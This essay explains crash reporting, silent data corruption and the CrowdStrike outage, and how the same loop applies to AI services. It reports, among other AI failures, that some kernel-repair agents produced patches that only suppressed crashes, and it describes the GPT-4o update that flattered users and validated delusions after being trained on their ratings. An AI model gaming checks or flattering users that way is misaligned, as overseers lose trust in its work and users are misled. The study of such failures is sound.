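The programmer also has to know how many people are running version 2.2. Glerum and colleagues estimate this by counting how often that version appears in reports of bugs that the update did not affect.

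The more frequent the bug was, the sooner the maker can be sure the fix worked. Suppose 5% of users have installed 2.2. If the fix had failed, about 30 reports a day would still arrive, so one day without any would be enough to show that it worked. For a bug a hundredth as frequent, a failed fix would produce about two reports a week, and about one week in eight would pass without any.

A regression shows up as a bucket that exists only in the new version. The maker has to scale its report count by the share of users who have upgraded. If the 5% who have upgraded send 300 reports a week, the bug will produce 6,000 a week once everyone has upgraded, more than the bug fixed in version 2.2 did. Microsoft and several other companies use WER's data this way around major releases.

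In 2007 WER began receiving reports of crashes caused by a flaw in one model of processor. The processor's maker had already documented the flaw but did not know how often it occurred until Microsoft provided the figures. The maker immediately issued new microcode, the built-in instructions that control the processor, and Windows Update began delivering it on the tenth day of the outbreak. Within two days, reports had fallen to 20% of their peak. This is good evidence that the fix worked, since little else would have cut the crashes so sharply at that moment.

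The fall in Renos reports is harder to interpret, because the reports came from fairly few machines stuck in a crash loop. The machine that had sent 27,000 reports stopped sending them once it had updated itself. The drop shows that the remedy worked on infected computers that could still reach Windows Update, but not how many people had recovered.

The company that halved its share of kernel crashes most likely cut its own crashes by about half. A share can also fall because everyone else's crashes rise, but all other kernel crashes would have had to double in five months to explain the whole change. The figures don't separate the effect of the company's 20 repairs from that of other changes in the same updates.

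### What users' reports add to testing

Analysis tools caught 100,000 bugs in Vista, and WER found 5,000 more afterwards. Glerum's group concludes that the tools will find at least 20 bugs for every one that WER finds. But the tools ran first, and many of the bugs they caught might never have affected a user, like the rarest third of IBM's bugs. Early on, WER also exposed bugs in Windows NT and Office that had survived for more than five years because they occurred too rarely for anyone to isolate them in a lab.

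Bugs reported by WER are 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to be fixed as bugs reported by people, and there is more than one possible explanation. Microsoft's *The Windows Error Reporting Tool*, a blog post about the paper, attributes the difference to the recommendations that WER shows users, and compares automatic reports with people trying to fix the problem themselves. The paper compares two sources of bug reports for Microsoft's programmers and attributes the difference to the content of the reports.

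Besides the bias towards frequent bugs, the two groups probably contain different kinds of bug. People report misplaced buttons and confusing menus as well as crashes, and programmers may reasonably leave many of the non-crash complaints unfixed. Suppose programmers fix 60% of crashing bugs and 8% of all others, whoever reports them. If every WER bug is a crash and only a tenth of the human-reported bugs are, programmers will fix 60% of the first group and about 13% of the second. The WER bugs are then about 4.5 times as likely to be fixed, even though the source of a report has no effect in this example.

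!analyze also sets aside reports from machines with damaged code or faulty memory before a programmer sees them, whereas a vague customer complaint goes into the tracker and counts as an unfixed bug.

Some of the advantage is surely real, as Apple's experience with GWP-ASan's extra stack traces suggests. Measuring it properly would require comparing fix rates for crashes of similar frequency that differ only in who reported them, which the published figures do not allow.

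### Language models that diagnose and repair crashes

*Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models can take over part of the diagnosis by adding a likely fault location and a suggested repair to existing crash reports. The first location listed was correct for 10.6% of the original reports and 40% to 43% of the enhanced ones. In a manual check of 100 crashes, the developers' eventual repair appeared in 19 of the original reports, 29 of those enhanced by a model that answered directly, and 41 of those enhanced by a model that worked as an agent. The agent suggested a different repair for the other 59, which may or may not have been right.

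*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a system used daily by the maker of an Android app with tens of millions of daily users. About 300,000 crash reports arrive each day and fall into about 3,000 groups, of which about 800 are large enough to be worth dealing with. Ordinary code decides the order of the steps, finds the responsible function and the team that owns it, looks for a matching known crash, and ranks the recent code changes that might have caused the crash. A language model does the root-cause analysis partway through.

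A draft diagnosis now takes about eight minutes, compared with roughly four hours when people did the work, and about 85% of drafts go to the right team the first time. These figures measure speed and routing, not whether the drafts identify the correct cause.

Other researchers have gone on to repair. Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *kAgent*, worked on crashes in the kernel of Linux, the open-source operating system, which has over 20 million lines of code. The crashes came from Syzkaller, a fuzzing tool that saves a small program, the reproducer, that triggers each crash again. Their agent works in a loop:

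1. It reads the crash report, the source code and a record of the functions that ran, then writes several explanations and a plan to fix each.
2. It writes candidate patches for the best explanation and discards those that do not compile.
3. It rebuilds the kernel with the patch that best fits the explanation and runs the reproducer for up to ten minutes.
4. If the kernel still crashes, it uses the result to revise the explanation or the patch.

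The agent stopped 54.5% of the crashes, and about 65% when the researchers told it which files to look at. A patch can stop a crash without repairing the bug, so they also studied 79 patches by hand and judged 32% equivalent to the developers' own fixes.

Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, tested newer models on a larger set of 534 Linux bugs reported between April 2024 and December 2025. They counted a crash as stopped if the patched kernel survived 25 runs of the reproducer. Many kernel bugs cause a crash only some of the time, so a patched kernel that still crashed in one run in ten would pass this check about 7% of the time. A language model then voted nine times on whether the patch had the same structure and logic as the developers' fix. On earlier patches, its verdicts matched human judgments about 90% of the time.

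| Setup | Stopped the crash | Matched the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, without testing its patches | 58% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, testing as it worked | 75% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, at least one of ten attempts | 90% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, testing, with a limit of $5.60 per bug | 74% | 20% |

The matching rule is strict, and a valid repair can differ from the developers', so the share of Claude Opus 4.5's repairs that are valid lies between 20% and 74%. The models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

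In the first two rows, the agent stopped far more crashes when it could test its patches, but it matched no more of the developers' fixes. Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the extra successful patches only suppressed the crash. They found some that returned early to avoid the failing line and others that quietly changed a bad value to a valid one.

The agents also matched a larger share of the fixes that predated the models' training cutoff. Over ten attempts, Gemini 3 Pro matched 33% of those and 26% of the later ones. It may have seen some of the older fixes in training. A software maker's own new crashes resemble the later group, because their fixes can't have been in the training data.

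Crash counts cannot catch this kind of false repair either. An agent could stop Notepaper's crash by making SaveDocument return at once whenever the document has no name. The new version would send WER no reports from that function, and the programmers would see the bucket empty as expected, but people who clicked Save on an unnamed document would lose their work without any message. A person who read the patch would probably notice the problem, and a ship assert that checked after every save that the file exists would probably detect it.

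## Judging whether a kind of failure suits this method

A bucket can also empty when a failure still occurs but no longer produces reports, so the counts can guide repairs only for some kinds of failure. The failures must happen often enough across all users to form a pattern, software must be able to detect them, and someone must be able to trace them to something that can be changed. The harm they cause must also be limited, because the method relies on reports of failures that have already happened to somebody.

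### Frequent across all users

The rate that matters is the rate at which reports reach the maker:

expected reports per month = hours of use per month × failures per hour × share of failures reported

A bug from the rarest class in Adams's IBM data causes a failure once in 5,000 years of running time, or about 44 million hours. If 10 million machines each run the program for 100 hours a month, they run it for a billion hours, and the bug causes about 23 failures a month. If users report 45% of them, the maker gets about ten reports a month. At that rate of use, a single user would wait about 36,500 years to see the failure once.

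Ten reports a month are enough for WER to collect its usual three dumps. But if each repair adds an expected 50 crashes a month, as assumed earlier, fixing this bug would make the program slightly worse.

A small maker could not find the same bug this way. On 10,000 machines instead of 10 million, it would cause about one failure every 44 months, and the maker would get a report about once every eight years.

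When a failure depends on a particular action, counting actions works better than counting hours. Notepaper's users print labels 10,000 times a month, and one printing in 100,000 crashes because of a very long name. That is one crash every ten months. With 45% of crashes reported, a report arrives about every 22 months, so crash reporting is no help with this bug.

A reasonable minimum is three expected reports. If failures happen independently and the maker expects m reports in some period, the chance of getting none is e⁻ᵐ, or about 5% when m is 3. But one report may not be worth investigating. In a reply to Gabriele Svelto of Mozilla, the developer of a widely installed phone app said its crash reports included a great many crashes that each appeared only once. After a new release, he ignores a new crash until he has seen it twice.

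Individual users and small groups are poor judges of how often software fails. In the 30-day study of MSN Explorer by Glerum and colleagues, fewer than 1% of users had a failure. Someone who followed 100 of those users for the month would have had at least a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Yet a rate just under 1% would mean that almost 36,000 of the 3.6 million people who tried the prerelease version had a failure.

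Testing before release has the same weakness. If the chance of failure is p per use, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n such uses, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but cannot say that it is zero.

Suppose Notepaper's testers save 10,000 documents without a crash. The crash rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 crashes a month if users save 10 million times a month. Such a test would miss the division-by-zero bug, which crashes one save in 100,000, nine times out of ten. To show that a failure happens less than once in 5,000 years, a lab would need 131 million hours without that failure, which would take 1,000 machines 15 years of running continuously. The 10 million users would run the program for that many hours in four days, or in nine days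 if they report 45% of their failures.

Both calculations assume that future use resembles past use. A bug that needs a particular input causes no failures until that input arrives, however many hours the software has run. It may then cause failures on many machines at once, as the CrowdStrike bug did in July 2024.

### Able to report itself

Automated crash reporting does not detect silent data corruption, because the program never crashes. The processor itself makes an error, and the program finishes normally with wrong output and no sign of a problem.

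*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traces one case at Facebook, now Meta, in detail. The company stored files in compressed form and decompressed them on request. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size and skipped it if the size was zero. On one machine, the calculation sometimes gave zero for a file that had contents, so the software never wrote the decompressed copy. The only symptom was missing files, and the machine's system and kernel logs recorded no errors.

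The engineers logged every step on every machine the job used and found the faulty one. They then reduced the job to a single thread. Core 59 of the processor always computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly computed 142 for 1.1⁵². The error caused no crash, so a crash reporter would not have sent a report. Tests on hundreds of thousands of the company's machines eventually found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data.

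Google's engineers reported a similar problem four years later. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption. The counts are a lower bound because tests miss some of these chips. In tests on two kinds of server, the median defective processor produced a wrong output about once every 51 days. The engineers also added checks to thousands of AI training jobs, covering 1% of the running time, and found a similar rate in defective AI chips.

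At those rates, a company with 100,000 chips would have about 100 defective ones, which would together produce about two wrong outputs a day. That would be enough reports for a useful bucket, but a wrong output doesn't trigger a report, so Google had to look for the defective machines. The table shows how it found them on one widely used server platform, including machines whose chips caused crashes instead of silent corruption.

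| How Google found the defective machine | Share |
|---|---|
| Tests in the few days before the machine took on any work | 12% |
| Tests on machines already in service, or briefly out of service | 29% |
| Known warning signals and suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks that programmers had built into important services | 10% |

Nearly half of the machines did give some sign, which is possible because a chip that corrupts data can also cause crashes and hangs. The table can't include defective machines that Google has not found.

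Some wrong results are easy to recognise, such as infinity or "not a number", the value a computer uses for undefined results like zero divided by zero. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a graphics processor of the kind companies use to train AI models, running 63 small test programs over more than three million hours of simulation. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number", so a check for those values would have missed about 99% of them. The figure may differ for real faults and full-sized programs, but it would have to be many times higher for such a check to catch most of the corruption.

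For failures like these, the formula needs another factor:

expected reports = hours of use × failure rate × share detected × share reported

Suppose Notepaper drops a paragraph in one save out of 100,000, so that users lose 100 paragraphs a month. The program detects none of these losses, so the maker gets no reports. A ship assert that counted the paragraphs after every save would detect all 100 losses, and the maker would get about 45 reports. If it counted them after only one save in 100, to keep the program fast, it would detect one loss a month.

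To measure what share of failures is detected, a maker can cause the failure on purpose. Notepaper's testers could delete a paragraph during 1,000 test saves and count the reports that arrive. A more general check is to do each calculation twice on different hardware and compare the answers. This can catch errors that nobody foresaw, but it roughly doubles the computing work, and Mitra and colleagues consider it too expensive for ordinary data centers. It also would not catch the lost paragraph, because a bug in the code gives the same wrong answer on both machines.

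### Traceable to something that can be changed

The next difficulty is that a report may point to code that works correctly. In March 2026 Svelto estimated how often this happens to Firefox because of bad memory chips. A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, and a worn or faulty chip can return a 1 where the program stored a 0, an error called a bit flip. Many bit flips do no visible harm, but if the bit belongs to an address, the program may try to read memory that doesn't exist and crash.

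Mozilla received about 470,000 crash reports in one week, and its software marked about 25,000 of them, or one in 19, as possible bit flips. The software reads the minidump to find the address that caused the crash, removes any offset that the failing instruction had added, and checks whether changing a single bit would make the address valid.

Svelto considers this method conservative and thinks the true number is at least twice as high, or up to 10% of all crashes. Excluding crashes caused by shortages, such as running out of memory, he estimates the share at about 15%. These figures imply that shortages cause about a third of Firefox's crashes.

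After the whole browser crashes, Firefox's crash reporter also tests the memory directly. It writes patterns into as much as 1 GiB of memory, reads them back and looks for differences, for at most three seconds. Svelto writes that this test found one real hardware problem for every two crashes that looked like bit flips.

That result strongly supports bad memory as a common cause, since so brief a test will miss many faults. It is also surprisingly high. Svelto says that a faulty machine very often has only one bad bit, and testing a random 1 GiB of a 16 GiB machine would find that bit about one time in 16. The test may tend to get the same memory that the browser has just given up, or the machines that crash may have more bad bits than usual. It would help to know how often the test finds errors after crashes that did not look like bit flips, but Svelto gives no figure.

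Several people who replied to him raised objections, some of which he had anticipated.

- Machines with bad memory crash more often, so a tenth of crashes does not mean a tenth of users. Suppose every machine has one crash a year from Firefox's own bugs, and one machine in 100 also has 11 from bad memory. Bad memory then causes about 10% of the crashes but affects 1% of the users. Svelto agrees that the figure is skewed, though he says one machine generally does not send many reports. He can't measure the effect, because Mozilla's reports do not identify users.
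- Users choose whether to send reports, and those who do may have unusual machines. The crashes that nobody reports may have different causes.
- A software bug can look like a bit flip. A program that reads just past the end of a 4,096-byte block may use an address that differs by one bit from the start of the block. Svelto knows of this case and says it is uncommon.
- The method also misses bit flips. Parts of Firefox are in Rust, a programming language that checks its data and stops the program cleanly when something is wrong. By then, the evidence of the flipped bit may be gone.

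The 10% estimate is therefore plausible, but it is one engineer's extrapolation, and it is a share of crashes, not of users. The smaller figure of about 5% comes directly from the reports. Svelto also found a very strong link between these crashes and the age of the machine. This is what one would expect if memory wears out, but old machines also differ from new ones in other ways.

Such crashes distort the ranking because they cluster in certain parts of the code. Many happen in Firefox's garbage collector, which searches memory for data the program no longer needs and reads so many addresses that it is likely to hit a faulty one. Svelto noticed the problem when his colleagues were trying to diagnose seemingly impossible crashes in the collector. A programmer who went by bucket size would have spent weeks on code that had no bug. Faults in Intel's Raptor Lake processors caused similar trouble.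 Mozilla's automatic system filed so many bugs for crashes specific to those processors that the staff stopped counting them.

Windows has the same problem with overclocking, which means running a processor faster than its maker intended. WER detects it by comparing the processor's measured speed with the speed in its product name. Nearly 5% of crash reports came from overclocked machines while Microsoft was testing the second service pack for Windows XP, and around 1% did after the release. By 2009 the share was 1% to 2% overall but around 12% on 64-bit Windows, according to Glerum and colleagues. They conclude that overclocking is more common among people who test early versions, so a maker who ranks bugs by testers' reports alone will overrate some bugs. These figures include some crashes that would have happened at normal speed.

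Data centers have the opposite difficulty of proving that a chip is at fault. Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective chips to their makers for a full diagnosis, choosing the ones that seem most worth studying. Even among those, the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of cases, partly because they often cannot run Google's full workloads. Mitra and colleagues also describe programmers looking for bugs in their own code when the cause was a defective chip.

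The most useful test is whether crashes cluster at one place in the code or on particular machines. A bug in the code crashes many machines at the same place, while bad memory crashes a few machines in many places. Grouping reports by machine makes this easy to see. Svelto says companies that collect identifying data can spot users with bad memory this way, but doing so reduces privacy. If the software maker has the input that caused a failure, it can also run that input on a second machine. This would have revealed the fault in Facebook's case if anyone had known which calculation to repeat.

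Some crashes can be prevented even when the software maker's own mistakes didn't cause them. New microcode removed most of the crashes caused by the 2007 processor flaw. Svelto says that Mozilla cut Firefox's out-of-memory crashes by about 80%, although a shortage of memory isn't a bug in the usual sense. But when a memory chip is worn, the only remedy is for the owner to replace it. Svelto would like Firefox to tell such users, but hasn't yet found wording that doesn't look like the many scams that claim a computer is broken.

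### Bearable until the fix arrives

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was frequent and triggered crash reports automatically, and engineers quickly traced it to a line of code. Crash reporting still could not prevent the damage, because nearly all of it happened in the first 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors Windows computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel and starts before most other software. The company sends it small data files at least several times a year so that it can recognise new kinds of attack without a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files went wrong.

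1. In February 2024, Falcon 7.11 gained the ability to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to talk to one another. The definition of this feature listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.
2. In the tests, the rule for input 21 was a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never looked at the missing value. The same was true of the first files that CrowdStrike sent to customers.
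3. On July 19, the company sent a file with a specific rule for input 21. The program that checks each file before release assumed that 21 inputs would be there, and passed it.
4. Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20. It read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

Four such files were released between March 5 and April 24, and all worked as expected. The failure rate in the formula was zero, and no number of hours without a failure would have exposed the bug.

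CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of 109,000 machines a minute. To limit the damage to 10,000 machines at that pace, CrowdStrike would have had to withdraw the file within six seconds.

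The reports themselves were excellent evidence. The crash dumps that Microsoft and CrowdStrike each published show the same failing instruction, 922,861 bytes into CrowdStrike's driver, so even WER's simplest label would have grouped the crashes together. According to Microsoft's data in Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage*, the driver went from no crashes the day before to over 4 million, on more than 2 million machines. About a quarter of the affected machines had therefore sent a report.

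The crash reports came too late because a machine reports a kernel crash only after it has restarted, and WER, as Glerum and colleagues described it, counted labels once a day. The repair was even slower. Many machines crashed again each time they started, which TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* calls reboot loops. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the rest. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* reports that somebody had to start Windows on those machines in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file.

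CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22. A week later, about 99% of its Windows installations were online again, which is within normal variation. Unlike the affected CrowdStrike machines, those infected with Renos could download their fix themselves.

How much harm a maker should expect before a fix arrives depends on

failures before withdrawal = machines reached per minute × minutes until withdrawal × chance that a machine fails

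multiplied by the harm of each failure. The maker can reduce the first factor by releasing an update in stages, to a small group of machines first and then to larger ones. Falcon's program code already went out this way, first inside CrowdStrike and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The data files did not.

The July file crashed nearly every machine that used it, so a first group of 100 would have been enough to reveal the problem. Rarer failures need larger groups. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, a failure that hits one machine in 1,000 needs a group of 3,000 for a 95% chance of happening at least once. If only a quarter of machines report, the group has to be 12,000 for the same chance of receiving a report. The trial also has to last long enough for the failure to appear, which could take weeks for a bug that depends on the date or on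 a slow memory leak.

Releasing security software in stages leaves machines in the later groups without the new protection while they wait. In this case the delay would have done little harm, because the file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike now tests every new file, releases it to successively larger groups, pausing after each to examine the data, and lets customers choose when and where to install it. It also corrected the number of inputs and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. Those two repairs remove this bug, while the staged release also limits the damage from bugs that nobody has found.

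Microsoft has also advised security companies to keep less of their software in the kernel, because code there cannot fail and restart as an ordinary program can. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a September 2024 meeting where it and these companies compared ways of releasing updates safely. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston is working with competitors* (2025), Microsoft's head of operating-system security said the work with rival companies was continuing.

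### A checklist

A maker who is deciding whether to rely on reports for some kind of failure can work through these steps.

1. Multiply the monthly hours of use, or the number of times people do the relevant thing, by the failure rate, the share detected and the share reported. If the answer is below three, a month may easily pass without a single report.
2. If the failure has never happened, use 3 divided by the number of clean uses as the highest likely rate, and work out how many failures a month that would allow. Then list the inputs and settings that nobody has tried yet, because the clean uses are no evidence about those.
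3. Cause the failure deliberately 100 times and count the reports. If few arrive, write a check that detects the failure before ranking it against others.
4. See whether the reports come from many machines at one place in the code, or from a few machines at many places. Repeat a failing case on a second machine if possible.
5. Name the change that would stop the failure and the person who could make it. If nobody could, filter those reports out so that they do not bury the others.
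6. Estimate how many failures would happen before anybody could withdraw the software, and how bad each would be. If the total is too much, release to a smaller group first. If a single failure would be too much, find the bug before release by other means, because reports can only arrive afterwards.

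## Running the same loop on a deployed AI model

When the language model behind an AI service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude gives a wrong or harmful answer, there is no equivalent of a processor fault. The model returns fluent text, and the server records a completed request. The makers of these services still have to find, group and repair failures, but they need a different method for each step.

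| Step | Crash reporting | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | A fault starts the reporter | User ratings, complaints, refusals, automatic classifiers |
| Group | Position of the fault in the code | Similarity between conversations |
| Rank | Number of reports | Size of the group, weighed by somebody's view of the harm |
| Diagnose | Stack traces and dumps | Comparisons between servers, settings, versions and training runs |
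| Repair | A new version of the code | Rollback, filters, new instructions or retraining |
| Confirm | The crash is missing from the new version | Tests, and the rate of the behaviour in new conversations |

Repairs reach users faster with the AI service because the model runs on the maker's servers. Most users get a fix as soon as the maker deploys it, whereas Notepaper's users moved to version 2.2 gradually. Privacy is harder to protect, because a conversation is mostly customer data and is often the only record of the failure, while WER's bucket label contains no customer data.

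### Noticing a bad answer

Users can press a thumbs-down button or type a complaint. Software can count refusals, but a refusal may have been correct. A classifier, a model trained to recognise one kind of content, can flag conversations automatically, but like a ship assert, it finds only what its makers anticipated.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how often users signal that something has gone wrong. It uses 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Three AI models tagged signals in each conversation, such as a user expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from the tags whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had given any sign of it.

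It marked 62,557 conversations as failures. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of them and a clear sign in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss most failures, even if its software recognised every complaint.

The percentages have limitations. A second model agreed with Opus 4.6 on 94% of a sample, but both worked from the same tags, so their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so couldn't object in a later one. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%.

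Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user read the new answers.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, probably because programmers can run the code and see that it is wrong. Ranking failures by complaints would therefore overrate coding failures, much as ranking crashes by submitted reports would underrate those in Firefox's background processes.

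### Grouping conversations

Anthropic's engineers described a system for grouping conversations in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A language model extracts facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts one of these descriptions, such as the topic, into an embedding and groups conversations whose embeddings are close together.
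3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which staff can browse as a map and colour by features such as the share of refusals.

Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, analyzing 100 million conversations a day, equal to WER's load of error reports, would cost about $49,000 a day.

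Two crashes at the same instruction probably have the same cause, but two requests in one of these groups may share only a subject. One request for help with a résumé may fail because the model invented a qualification, and another because a server was misconfigured. That server would also spoil answers about cooking and tax, so its failures would be spread across Clio's whole map. The size of a group shows how many people asked for something, but it is a poor guide to how many failures one repair would prevent.

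Clio is more useful for checking other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how worrying they were, then compared the average score of each group of conversations with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged that group. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, staff found mistakes in the classifiers. The classifiers had flagged harmless résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Some disagreements may instead have been mistakes by the scoring model.

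Clio is weak at finding rare failures, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. To protect privacy, it normally discards groups with few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. If a failure happens once in a million conversations, a sample of a million would probably contain one or two cases at most, which Clio would drop or put in a larger group about the same topic. Anthropic's safety staff turn off the minimum for their own investigations, but Clio still works by finding patterns across conversations.

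Potts and Sudhof's work is closer to bucketing, because it groups conversations by how they went wrong. The most common group is "the walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves. Others include plausible answers to a question the user didn't mean, and wrong answers given with complete confidence. Potts and Sudhof suggest that a company could compute these groups continuously and choose a different kind of remedy for each. The groups still describe symptoms, since a confident wrong answer could come from a gap in the training data, a bad instruction or a bug on the server.

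### Three bugs that looked like one

Some failures of an AI service come from ordinary software bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three bugs in the software that runs the Claude models degraded their answers between August and early September 2025.

| Bug | Began | What users might see | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | Worse answers | September 4 |
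| A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's AI chips | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| A change to the code that picks each word exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | Odd word choices | September 4 |

The first bug at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one misrouted message. Some had many, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the earlier request.

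Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared, and fixed that bug 30 days after it appeared. It finished dealing with the compiler bug on September 12, when it noticed that complaints about an older model, Claude Opus 3, fit the same pattern and rolled back the change there too.

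Anthropic runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and releases changes to small groups first. It says its tests did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging also hides a problem that affects few requests. As an invented example, suppose a correctly configured server answers 70% of test questions correctly and a misconfigured one answers 60%. The table shows how many questions each side of a comparison would need for the difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

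| Comparison | Difference in score | Questions needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after the bug, with 0.8% misrouted | 0.08 points | 2.6 million |
| The same, with 16% misrouted | 1.6 points | 6,700 |
| Wrong servers against right servers | 10 points | 180 |

When 0.8% of requests are affected, separating the answers by server lets a comparison use thousands of times fewer of them than averaging over all traffic. WER's bucket labels separate crashes by program version for a similar reason. But someone has to suspect the servers first, and a test that bypasses the faulty routing would find no difference. Anthropic has since said it will run tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

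Anthropic could not separate the causes from the complaints either, because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Most users saw nothing wrong while others had repeated problems, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect a complaint to one of its recent changes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A crash report would have included the module and version automatically.

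The compiler bug was hard to find even with engineers looking for it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and chooses at random among the likely ones. A shortcut for finding the likely ones sometimes returned completely wrong results. An earlier workaround hid this until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same request might work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

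Even so, the engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the fault and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code looked like one broad decline in quality, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer, a bug had repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new instruction had limited the length of its messages. Anthropic's tests and its employees' own use did not reproduce the problems at first. The company credits users who sent feedback or posted specific examples with identifying the problems.

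Only the second of those changes was a bug in the usual sense. The other two worked as intended but had side effects that testing the code would not have found. The instruction on length had passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic withdrew it after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. A model's tendency to please users at the expense of the truth or their interests is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

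OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the update before its release:

- Its standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a small trial, some users got the new model and others the old one. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery as such.

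The company gave more weight to the tests and the trial than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. A bigger trial would not have helped. People tend to like flattery, so more users would only have made the favourable result look more certain. Releasing in stages would have limited the damage CrowdStrike caused because a crashed machine is easy to recognise. A staged release protects users less when the failure raises the company's main measure.

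OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, its monitoring and users' feedback had made the problem clear. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea, including delusions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI removed much of this behavior by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

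ChatGPT's flattery took about three days to detect, while Anthropic's routing bug took about three weeks. The most likely reason is that every ChatGPT user got the update within two days, and it changed answers on every subject in the same direction. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, so even a small proportion who recognised the flattery could produce many complaints.

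OpenAI's early explanation is that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

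The ratings were therefore both a failure detector and a training target. Training a model to earn better ratings will reduce bad ratings whether or not its answers improve. Likewise, Notepaper's maker would learn little from crash counts if its programmers could lower them by disabling the crash reporter.

### Where a learned behaviour is

Anthropic's engineers could find the routing rule and the shortcut calculation, change them, and check that the fault had gone. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, came from training, which had adjusted a vast number of numerical values, called parameters, that work together to produce every answer. Nobody knows how to find the parameters responsible for flattery and correct them as a programmer would correct SaveDocument. OpenAI could add an instruction or go back to an older set of parameters, but going back also meant losing whatever was good in the update.

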